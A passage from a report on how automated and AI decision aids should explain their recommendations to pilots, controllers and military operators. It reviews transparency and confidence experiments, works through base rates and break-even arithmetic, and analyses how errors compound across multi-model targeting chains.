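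Festor, Birbil and Faisal (2026) distinguish two forms of counterfactual explanation. A point counterfactual gives one value that would change the output, such as a crosswind of 35 knots, while an interval counterfactual gives the whole range, such as anything below 38 knots. The range is probably more useful to a pilot, because the single value doesn't show that 36 knots would also change the output. In an online experiment, they compared both forms with a list of the most influential inputs and with no explanation. They note that hardly any experiments have tested such counterfactual variants on users.

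Operators seem to want contrastive explanations most when the machine surprises them. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who shared ethically difficult decisions with a software agent said its explanations were useful but rarely asked for one, mainly because of time pressure. They usually asked when the agent's choice conflicted with their own first decision. In one arrangement, the agent decided so fast that the experts felt overwhelmed, and they thought they learned more from watching it than from reading.

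This fits the test pilots' accounts of checking by exception, though both findings rest on self-reports. It suggests explaining why the software chose its recommendation over the option the operator had in mind. The software can often make a good guess at that option, because an airline flight plan usually names an alternate airport and a military staff has a current plan. A recommendation that differs from either one could include the reason for the difference.

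It is harder to establish which type of explanation works best. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested several types, including counterfactuals, by giving people written problems with a virtual agent's explanation beside each. It reports that participants who found the agent more explainable also trusted it more and performed better. But participants saw a running score and the correct answer after every question, and they rated the agent only at the end, so some may have rated it highly because they had done well.

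*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation types on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. The study used a simulator in which the situation kept changing, which is much closer to an operator's work than written problems are.

### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

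Most of the evidence on the SAT levels comes from simulated control of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants ran missions with a mixed group of these vehicles while an agent proposed a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. The display showed basic information alone, basic information with the agent's reasons, or basic information with both its reasons and its uncertainty. Participants performed better when they saw the reasons, without becoming slower or reporting a higher workload.

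*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this experiment and four others for the Australian defence department. Showing the machine's reasons generally improved performance, but the results for showing its uncertainty conflicted. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas Selkowitz and colleagues found that reasons raised trust and uncertainty did not. Only the Selkowitz experiment measured situation awareness. Reasons and forecasts improved it, but the improvement disappeared once the display also showed uncertainty. Participants in the Mercado experiment found the display more usable with uncertainty on it, while those in an experiment by Stowers and colleagues found it less usable.

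In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that some information made operators more complacent, meaning more likely to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. In the first experiment, seeing the agent's reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding further, ambiguous information made them more complacent again, and their performance fell. In a second experiment, the reasoning made little difference. The problem may have been the effort of interpreting the text more than the amount of it, since an operator who cannot tell what a detail means may give up and go along with the machine.

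Chen and colleagues had predicted that workload would rise. It did not in these early studies, though a more transparent display did raise workload in an experiment with US Army aviators.

A larger, more recent experiment shows where the benefit comes from. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each. The students had 25 seconds per mission to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed little more than the weight the adviser gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed bar graphs of the adviser's calculations, with a symbol for each weather or terrain effect they included.

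The graph therefore showed the adviser's mistakes. If the adviser had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol was missing, and if it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the number was wrong. With the graphs, students accepted good advice more often, chose faster, and reported less workload and more trust. But they did not reject bad advice more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong.

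Tatasciore and colleagues note that people also tended to agree with the machine in earlier vehicle experiments. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), higher transparency led people to reject bad advice less often and made them worse overall at telling good advice from bad. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants in advance how reliable the machine would be. Transparency helped participants reject bad advice from the less reliable machine, but not from the more reliable one. People may read an explanation closely only when they already expect a mistake.

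In these experiments, transparency mostly made people less likely to reject good advice and did little to help them spot errors. That helps a staff that distrusts its software, but it would have done little for the Patriot crew.

Longer explanations may help more when the problem is unclear. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes an experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent's help and received either basic or more advanced explanations. Participants did worse on every measure when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. A display could therefore keep explanations brief when the evidence clearly supports one diagnosis and add reasons when it does not.

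### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers summarizing the field disagree about whether more transparency always helps. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara found in the same year that the most transparent display was not always the best. Chen co-wrote most of the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, so the disagreement is partly about how to describe the same results. "Consistently" is hard to defend, however, because extra information hurt performance in some experiments.

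Two later reviews, by van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*), are mostly favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite both as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or raising their workload. However, Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi did this because of shortcomings in the existing narrative reviews, which summarise studies in words without combining their numbers.

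The reviews cover different studies and address somewhat different questions. Bhaskara's five studies come mainly from one research group and use similar tasks. The wider literature covers air traffic control, search and rescue, industrial process control and support for ground troops, and "transparency" can mean something different in each. Rajabiyazdi's review of ten studies was limited to studies that reported task performance in a form that could be combined. Task performance is also a broader measure than whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice, because someone can use the advice better without doing the whole job better.

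Counting results and averaging them can lead to different conclusions from the same studies. Suppose transparency raised scores by 8 points in six experiments and lowered them by 7 in the other four. Someone who counts will report that most studies found a benefit. But the average gain is only 2 points, and the results vary so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about 7.5.

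Rajabiyazdi's result is therefore compatible with some displays helping a lot and others doing harm. The average effect matters less to a designer than which information helps on a similar task. The evidence best supports giving clear reasons that bear directly on the choice, though even those have mainly helped people accept good advice.

### Confidence

A machine is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that out of 100 recommendations marked "80%", about 80 are correct. In a test of only 100 such recommendations, a perfectly calibrated machine could be right anywhere from about 72 to 88 times by chance. Narrowing that range to two percentage points either way takes about 1,500 cases. For rare events such as missile attacks, only simulation can supply that many. Stating confidence is even harder when several models feed into one another.

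To be useful, a confidence figure has to be calibrated and also higher for good advice than for bad. An adviser that is right 75% of the time and marks every recommendation "75%" is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use the figure to tell which recommendations are wrong.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether a figure that meets both conditions helps. About half of their students saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the adviser was right at those rates. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability.

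When the adviser was labelled only somewhat confident, the students took longer, reported more workload and rejected more of its advice, both good and bad. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt people to check the bar graphs for the error. They found no sign of this, since the graphs did not change the effect of the labels.

Even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely right than wrong, which helps to explain the result. A student with no time to check should have accepted all the advice and would have been right 75% of the time. Rejecting all the less confident advice would have lowered that to 65%.

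McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a benefit in showing pilots the machine's changing confidence as they dealt with ice building up on their aircraft. As Tatasciore and colleagues recount, these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only the machine's overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time. Many pilots rejected all of it, which was usually correct but meant losing the good advice too.

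So a confidence figure is most useful when it moves the operator from one decision to the other. The quantities in the break-even rule show where that happens. If accepting wrong advice costs *L* and rejecting right advice costs *M*, an operator who cannot check should accept when

confidence > *L* / (*L* + *M*)

With the earlier values of 100 and 50, the threshold is 67%. The operator should still accept the advice if confidence falls from 90% to 80%, but should reject it if confidence falls to 60%. If the loss from a wrong acceptance is 1,000, the threshold rises to 95%, and the operator should reject the advice at all three confidence levels. A designer can work out such thresholds in advance with the people who set the rules of engagement, and the display can then show whether confidence is above or below the threshold.

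Operators doing several jobs at once may benefit more from seeing the machine's confidence than the students did. Tatasciore and colleagues point to experiments by Wiczorek, Manzey and colleagues in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", led to better results than on-off alarms. Participants in those experiments also had a second task, which left them less time for checking. However, when people sorted images of coloured dots with a machine's help, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing its certainty as a rating, a ratio or a percentage.

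### The base-rate trap

A high accuracy figure can be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile contacts and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. If 20 out of 1,000 contacts are hostile, the detector flags 19 of them, along with 49 of the 980 harmless contacts. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct.

An operator who sees "95% accurate" beside an alarm will probably take the contact to be hostile, although it is more likely harmless. The detector stays the same in every row of this table, and only the share of hostile contacts changes:

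| Contacts that are hostile | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The first row shows how a detector can pass its tests and fail in the field. If developers test it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts, "95%" is a well-calibrated confidence for its alarms. The same figure is too high when almost all contacts are airliners. At the ratio of enemy missiles to coalition sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, only about one in 240 of this hypothetical detector's alarms would be right.

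For a decision about a single contact, "about 28 in 100 alarms like this are real" is more useful than the detector's accuracy. That number depends on an estimate of the share of contacts that are hostile, which may be poor at the start of a war, so a display could show the result for a low and a high estimate. It should also give a number when there is no alarm, since only one of the 932 unflagged contacts is hostile.

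A second alarm makes it much more likely that a contact is hostile if it is independent of the first. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19. The odds start at 2 to 98 and rise to 38 to 98 after one alarm, which gives the 28% probability. If a second, equally good detector whose errors are unrelated to the first's also raises an alarm, the odds rise to 722 to 98, a probability of 88%. If both detectors rely on the same faulty transponder reply, the second alarm may add nothing. So when a display shows that two sources agree, the operator needs to know whether they share an input.

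### What to drop first

As reading time shrinks, a designer can remove content in the order below. The recommended action stays throughout.

| Drop in this order | Keep it if | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine's goal and general method | The goal has changed, or a software update has changed the machine's behaviour | Judgement: operators can learn the rest in training |
| 2. Rejected alternatives | The operator probably expected one of them | Interviews with pilots and experts' accounts of when they asked for explanations |
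| 3. Confidence | It falls on the side of the threshold where the operator should reject the advice | Experiments with students and pilots; the threshold itself is arithmetic |
| 4. The forecast | It comes close to a hard limit, such as minimum fuel | Judgement: the vehicle experiments often added forecasts and reasons together |
| 5. The main reason | There is time to read even one short line | Experiments favour showing reasons; keeping only one is a judgement |

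The fourth step keeps the reasons and drops the forecast, although Chen and colleagues suggest the reverse. Reasons have more experimental support, and they more often contain something the operator can compare with another source. The order Chen and colleagues suggest would suit a machine whose data are sound but whose predictions often fail. No experiment has compared the two orders.

When only one reason remains, it should be the fact that would overturn the recommendation if it were wrong. Putting the limit beside the reading also shows the operator what would change the recommendation. The 47 words about Shannon then become "Divert to Shannon. Dublin crosswind 41, limit 38." This takes two seconds to read, like the level 1 version, but includes a number the crew can check with the tower.

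## Choosing the form and the moment

"Divert to Shannon. Dublin crosswind 41, limit 38" takes two seconds to read, but only if the pilot is free to look at the screen. A pilot flying an approach by hand may be able to listen but not to read. The same words take three to four seconds to say at an ordinary pace and may drown out a call from the controller. The form of an explanation therefore affects how long it takes and what it interferes with, and its timing determines whether the operator can attend to it.

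### Eyes, ears and hands

The times in this table are rules of thumb.

| Form | Eyes | Ears and voice | Hands | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the existing display | A glance | Free | Free | Has room for almost no reasons |
| Heat map | A glance or longer | Free | Free | Shows which inputs mattered, but not why |
| Short text | A second for every four words | Free | Free, or one press to open it | Takes the eyes off everything else |
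| Speech | Free | A second for every two or three words | Free | Competes with the radio, and nobody can skim it |
| Conversation | Busy if the reply is text | Busy if the reply is speech | Busy if the operator types | The operator has to think of the right question |

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, advise designers to spread signals across the senses so that one does not mask another. For simple situations with little uncertainty, they recommend numbers, icons and short sounds that appear only when triggered, and for complex, uncertain ones, graphs that stay on the screen. They drew this advice from 120 articles and revised it after 21 practitioners had used it to assess designs, so it has been tested more with designers than with operators. But it fits the Patriot case, where the crew saw a definite symbol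 for a very uncertain classification.

A heat map colours the parts of a display that most influenced the machine's output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026) compared AI advice with and without heat maps, using expert and student controllers. Brain-wave recordings and questionnaires showed that the maps reduced workload and made both groups more willing to use the AI. Students reported a greater effect of the AI on their work than experts did, but the maps helped both groups, so a designer may not need a separate form for each. Lower workload and greater willingness to use the AI do not show that controllers rejected more bad advice.

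### Conversation against a dashboard

Conversation is the most flexible form, and people tend to like it. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested whether it also leads to better decisions. They asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones, and the software was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another could open a dashboard of charts showing what had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence. Participants answered before using these tools and again afterwards.

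| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software in the end | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). People who could question the assistant were right 71% of the time, but accepting every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. Both tools helped people accept correct verdicts, but after using either one, more people also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

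The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the gap between dashboard and conversation could be due to chance. The participants had experience with AI but not necessarily with drones, and they worked after the attack was over. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people less inclined to look at the underlying data. If so, operators with a deadline would probably look even less. This danger exists even when the language model reports the evidence accurately, and inaccurate reporting would be a separate problem.

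Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue for explaining recommendations through conversation. They say that lists of influential inputs suit engineers, but that practitioners need to know why a recommendation makes sense in their own field. They base this on earlier theories of explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. They may well be right about what people want, but an explanation that makes good advice easy to accept can do the same for bad advice, and the drone experiment suggests that this happens.

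### Assistants that search the manuals

In a cockpit, a language model may be more useful for finding the right page than for arguing for a recommendation. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that a Stanford group built for a simulated Airbus A320. When a warning appears, the software collects flight data, warning messages, weather and information on nearby runways. It also retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents, and a language model uses all of this to write advice. The assistant gives advice only when a warning sounds or a pilot asks for help, and then answers follow-up questions.

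Three professional pilots tried the assistant on a suspected fuel leak and on the failure of two hydraulic pumps during a final approach. For the pump failure, it advised them to continue the landing because more systems might fail if they stayed in the air. The pilots liked getting a list of airports with reasons, and all three wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. Those who followed its advice resolved the problem faster, but three pilots are too few to show that the advice caused this.

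The same laboratory then worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on an assistant that runs on an iPad. Beach, in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, compares it to a very advanced search function for manuals. In the tests, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team wanted to know how the assistant affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of obscure faults, but was still analysing the results when the article appeared. By then, the team had also built a version that talks and can process images.

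Retrieval lets a pilot check advice against its source, provided the display shows the original passage. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures and found that they left out steps across repeated runs and departed from an aircraft's own requirements where these differed from general aviation knowledge. A pilot reading a neat summary under pressure could easily overlook an omitted step. It seems safer for the assistant to open the manufacturer's checklist at the right page without rewording it.

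### Always on the screen

The best-known argument against showing explanations all the time comes from a US Army experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 rated Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: keeping a drifting circle on target, putting out warning lights, retuning radios when they heard their callsign, and pumping fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks, scoring about 80 out of 100.

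A model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate passed an upper limit, the software picked a task to take over, and when it fell below a lower limit, the software picked one to give back. The experiment varied two things:

- **Handoff.** In voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest the change and the aviator decided. In forced sessions, the software made the change and the aviator could not reverse it.
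- **Transparency.** In transparent sessions, an extra panel plotted the estimated workload against the two limits and offered some settings. In opaque sessions, the aviator saw only the switches.

Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, in varying order. The simulation sometimes froze so that the aviators could answer questions about the situation. The researchers also recorded eye movements, pupil size, heart activity, task scores and the aviators' ratings of workload and trust.

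Vogl and colleagues report that transparency raised workload (η² = .35, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the display explains all the variation) and that comprehension and projection were better with the opaque display. Voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness (η² = .58) and trust (η² = .34), whereas transparency had no significant effect on trust. They conclude that Army aircraft should use opaque displays by default and that automation should take over only with the aviator's consent. They would reserve transparency for training, quieter phases of flight or moments when the aviator asks for it.

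The published averages fit only part of this conclusion. Higher numbers are better in the table's four rows of task and awareness scores.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
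| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Self-rated workload was almost the same with both displays (p = .765). Among the individual workload measures, only the warning-light score and multitasking efficiency differed significantly, and both were better with the transparent panel. A higher warning-light score means a faster response, according to the scoring formula in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024). Scores on the projection questions were also much better with the transparent panel. Comprehension was the only one of the three kinds of awareness question on which scores were better with the opaque display.

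The researchers reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. The most likely explanation is that they later read the reversed scores as if higher numbers still meant better performance. Unless the published table is wrong, the experiment does not show that transparency raised workload.

Aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often when the panel was there, so it did compete for attention. But it showed a moving graph and settings that explained when the automation would step in. It included no reasons, such as the crosswind at Dublin, for trusting or doubting a particular piece of advice. The tasks are also generic enough for non-pilots to learn. Vogl and colleagues want tests in better simulators and in real aircraft before anyone applies the results.

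The findings on handoffs have more support. Comprehension was clearly better when aviators made the decision themselves, and asking for their consent did not significantly raise workload (p = .205). Part of the gain may be memory, since one comprehension question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and people remember switches they pressed themselves. Of the individual trust measures, only the time aviators spent watching the automated fuel task differed significantly; their ratings of trust did not. Watching the task less may reflect trust, but when automation is imperfect, it may also reflect complacency.

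### On request

Showing an explanation only on request seems to avoid clutter, but none of the four Army conditions tested it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, in two experiments that used the vehicle-selection task from their earlier work. Participants had a basic display, a detailed one, or a choice between the two.

Given the choice, participants opened the detailed display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Raising the stakes made no difference. Having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate than it was with either fixed display. In this experiment, a permanently detailed display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When Tatasciore and colleagues combined all their experiments with this task, the detailed display had better results for accuracy, speed, workload and trust.

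This evidence gives little support to hiding explanations by default, at least for people with one task. It also suggests why a button for requesting explanations may not help people catch many errors. People press it when a decision feels hard, but a machine can be wrong about a case that looks easy. The operator on the Vincennes who called out a descent evidently felt no need to check his own readout.

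A more careful approach sorts the explanation into layers. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a psychological theory that people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. Earlier researchers had used the theory to define six layers for command systems, from a main claim that takes ten seconds to absorb to complete data that take more than an hour.

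The European project HAIKU adapted this method for the control tower at Alicante in Spain, where an assistant proposes the order in which aircraft use the single runway. After a first session with controllers, the designers removed layers nobody needed and kept four:

| Layer | Content | How the controller gets it | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | A click | Under 5 seconds |
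| 2 | Each aircraft's place, with a brief reason | Place always shown; hover for the reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps behind a change | A click | Under a minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

During busy periods, a controller can stop at the second layer. The brief reason there is the time the assistant expects the aircraft to use the runway and, after a change, the new order. It does not show what caused the change, such as an arriving aircraft that slowed down, so a controller who knows that the aircraft has since sped up would have to open the third layer to find the mistake. The fact most likely to overturn the advice belongs in the layer that everyone reads, even if something else has to move to a lower layer. The designers have so far reported only early sessions with simple prototypes, so nobody knows how often controllers open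 the third layer on a busy day.

### When the machine chooses the moment

Software could also wait until the operator can take in an explanation. In *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this ability directly. Eight licensed pilots went through a preflight checklist in a virtual Black Hawk helicopter while a sensor on the forehead tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The software used these readings to classify each pilot as underloaded, overloaded or in between. A language model then chose how to present the next step. An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly hand pointing at the right control, while an underloaded one might also get speech and text.

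The pilots' working memory was at a suitable load more often with the adaptive system than with the checklist alone or with guidance in randomly chosen forms, but for perception, random guidance did better than adaptive guidance. The adaptive system did not save a significant amount of time, and pilots made about one and a half times as many errors with it as with the checklist alone. Wen and colleagues suspect that the tips made pilots complacent. The system adapted the form and amount of guidance but not its timing, as every tip arrived ten seconds after the last correct action. No one has yet tested whether brain measurements can pick a better moment.

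Cruder signals are available without a sensor. An aircraft's computers track the phase of flight, whether another warning is sounding and whether someone is transmitting on the radio. Software can use these signals to hold back a minor explanation during an approach or a radio call. Pilots can learn this rule in advance, so the crew doesn't have to work out why the display changed.

### Making the operator pause

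Some designers want to slow the operator down with a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as giving their own answer first or waiting a few seconds for the recommendation. Nguyen and colleagues propose that operators of their drone software should have to compare the AI's claim with a chart before confirming a countermeasure. They did not test this step or measure how long it would take.

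In timed puzzles run by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer, but the share of poor advice they followed was 15 points lower. That delay would have used almost a quarter of the minute available to the Patriot crew and about 6% of the time available to the captain of the Vincennes. A pilot obeying a TCAS command could not spare 14 seconds.

The break-even rule shows when such a pause is worthwhile. If the advice is wrong one time in ten and each wrong acceptance does 100 units of harm, a 15-point reduction in wrong acceptances prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.5 units of harm per recommendation. A 14-second pause is then too long if each second of delay does more than about 0.11 units of harm. If a wrong acceptance does 1,000 units of harm, the limit rises to about 1.1 units per second. The calculation favors the pause because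 it ignores any good advice that people reject as a result.

If every recommendation came with a pause, people would also soon click through it out of habit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest slowing operators down when the machine's confidence is low. That would miss the worst cases, where the machine is confident and wrong, and their own test set included some of these. A better trigger might be an action that nobody can undo, or a recommendation that departs from the current plan. The pause can be short. Looking up one figure and saying it aloud probably takes about four seconds, although no experiment on pilots or commanders has measured that.

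### One fuel alert, second by second

Suppose an airliner is approaching Ireland from the west, bound for Dublin, when its left tank begins to lose fuel. The crew has minutes to decide, but in the first seconds they also have to fly the aircraft, silence the alarm and agree who does what. With invented figures, the alert could unfold like this:

| When | What the crew gets | Form | Reading time |
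|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | "Left fuel leak?" | A chime, and an amber mark beside the left tank's reading | Under 1 second |
| 3 seconds | "Left tank fell 2,100 kg; left engine burned 1,200." | One line under the mark | 2 seconds |
| 15 seconds | "Divert to Shannon. Landing fuel: Shannon 2,400 kg, Dublin 1,100. Minimum 1,500." | Text in the same place | 3 seconds |
| On request | Fuel graph since take-off, other airports, age of the data, the manufacturer's checklist page | One press for each | As long as the crew wants |

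The question mark appears because a faulty gauge could trigger the same alert. The line at three seconds gives the evidence that would show if the alert were wrong, which the crew can compare with the engine's fuel-flow reading and the quantity they wrote down at their last check. The line stays on the screen because the crew might not think to ask for it.

The recommendation appears 12 seconds later, because waiting that long uses little fuel and gives the pilots time to settle the aircraft. If someone is transmitting on the radio, the software can hold the recommendation until they finish, and either pilot can open it earlier with one press. The recommendation compares Shannon with Dublin because the crew expected to land at Dublin. The software doesn't read any of the text aloud, because the pilots will be talking to each other and to the controller.

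The pilot is forced to pause only when moving to open the crossfeed valve, which connects the two sides of the fuel system. Opening it is a natural response to an imbalance, but with a leak it can drain the good tank as well. The display could first prompt the pilot to read out both tank quantities, which might take four or five seconds.

Two minutes before touchdown, the same leak should be presented differently. The software would show the amber mark without the chime, display the line of evidence only if the crew pressed a button, and withhold the diversion advice unless the crew broke off the landing.

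## Explaining a recommendation that several models produced

The fuel alert was easy to explain because the crew could compare its few measurements with their own instruments. A targeting recommendation may come from five pieces of software, each using the previous one's output. Probasco and colleagues note that companies such as Palantir and Anduril promote products that combine awareness, planning and prediction. An operator may therefore not know which kind of model produced each part of the recommendation.

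### One recommendation in five steps

Suppose a battle manager reads, "Strike launcher at river crossing with infrared-guided bomb. Confidence 85%." The steps behind this invented example are typical. A drone photographed a vehicle near the crossing at 09:40, and a radar picked up a vehicle there at 10:02. *Data fusion* software, which merges reports that seem to concern the same object, joined the two reports into one track. Two classifiers, models that assign an object to a category, labelled the vehicle in the photo. A planner then matched the target with a weapon, and a language model turned the planner's output into a sentence.

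| Step | What it had | What it passed on | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A vehicle seen at an angle through haze | A photo from 09:40 and a radar contact from 10:02 | How poor the view was |
| Data fusion | Two reports 22 minutes apart | One track, stamped 10:02 | The age of the photo, and the chance that there are two vehicles |
| Classifiers | "Launcher" from one model, "fuel truck" from the other | "Launcher" | The disagreement |
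| Planner | Scores of 81 for an infrared-guided bomb and 79 for a radar-guided one | The infrared-guided bomb | The near tie and the rejected option |
| Language model | The planner's choice and its 85% confidence | One sentence | Any caveat the sentence leaves out |

Each of these omissions is reasonable, since a planner that received every photo and every doubt would be hard to build, but together they give the battle manager a false picture. The track combines the label "launcher" from the photo with the time from the radar. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel almost 15 kilometres in 22 minutes, so the launcher may have left and a fuel truck may have taken its place.

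Some steps are also easier to check than others. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that a person can look at the sensor data to see whether a classifier has found a tank. A plan can't be checked this way, and even its outcome may not show whether it was a good plan, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available.

### Why explaining each part is not enough

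Every model in the chain could explain its own step. The fusion software could show that the two contacts were 300 metres apart, the classifier could highlight the long box on the back of the vehicle, and the planner could show that a hot engine suits an infrared seeker. Even if all of this were true, it would not tell the battle manager that the strike depends on whether the vehicle in the photo is the one at the crossing now. The explanations would miss this weak point because it lies in an input, and each explanation assumes that its step's input is correct.

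Scores for how much each input mattered do not combine across steps. Suppose a classifier labels a vehicle in a photo, and a planner uses the label to recommend a strike. If the photo accounts for 80% of the classifier's result and the label accounts for 60% of the planner's, their product, 48%, does not measure how much the photo mattered to the recommendation. The planner receives only the label, so a slightly blurrier photo might change nothing, or it might change the label to "fuel truck" and remove the reason for the strike.

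To find out what the recommendation depends on, the software has to rerun the whole chain with one thing changed, for example with the other classifier's label or without the photo. The result is a counterfactual for the whole chain, such as "If fuel truck: no strike", which takes about a second to read. Producing it takes longer because a language model can give different answers to the same input, so the software would need several runs for each change to separate a real effect from this variation.

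### What the 85% leaves out

Suppose the sensor reports are right 95% of the time, the fusion 90%, the classification 90% and the planner 85%, and the recommendation is sound only if all four are right. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.654

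or about 65%. Errors in a real chain are seldom independent, because haze that spoils a photo can mislead both the fusion software and the classifier. In 100 recommendations, the four steps make 5, 10, 10 and 15 errors. If no two errors fall on the same recommendation, 40 recommendations are wrong and 60 are right. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the planner's 15 bad cases include all the others, and 85 are right. So the chain could be right anywhere from 60% to 85% of the time.

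The 85% on the battle manager's screen is therefore the best case. Given the consequences assumed earlier, an operator who cannot check advice should accept it only above 67% confidence, so showing 85% instead of 65% would change the decision from reject to accept.

How the developers measured each figure also matters. They often test a model on clean inputs. If each figure is the share of correct outputs when every earlier step was correct, multiplying the figures gives 65% whether or not the errors are independent. But the test inputs must then resemble those in the field. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston but may not work in Russia or Germany.

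Bad weather can have a similar effect. According to 2024 Pentagon figures repeated by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but a chain in which every step must be right can never be right more often than its worst step. If the classifier in the example dropped to 30%, the whole chain would drop to about 22%, assuming independent errors, while the screen would still show the planner's 85%.

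Some mistakes do no harm. If a model confuses two types of launcher, for example, the recommendation may still be sound, and the chain would then be right more often than these calculations suggest. Developers have to test the whole chain together to find out, and the result of that test is the one to display. Measuring a rate near 65% to within two percentage points takes about 2,200 test cases, and the developers would have to repeat at least part of the testing whenever they updated one of the models.

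### The infrared weapon and the cloud

A DASH-2 tool produced a real mismatch of this kind when it proposed an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. Cloud can block the heat that the weapon's sensor detects. Major General Claude told The War Zone that the two-week event had left too little time to build in "checks and balances".

The Air Force has not published how the tools worked, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The software may have had no weather data, used an old forecast, or lacked a rule connecting cloud with infrared sensors. In a typical chain, the planner should have flagged the problem, because it is the first step that combines information about the weapon, the target and the weather. The classifier runs before anyone has chosen a weapon.

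If the planner had no weather data, explaining its choice would not have exposed the gap. A list of the factors that most influenced the choice can include only factors the planner used. Cloud would be missing from that list, but it would also be missing if the planner had used cloud data that made little difference to the choice.

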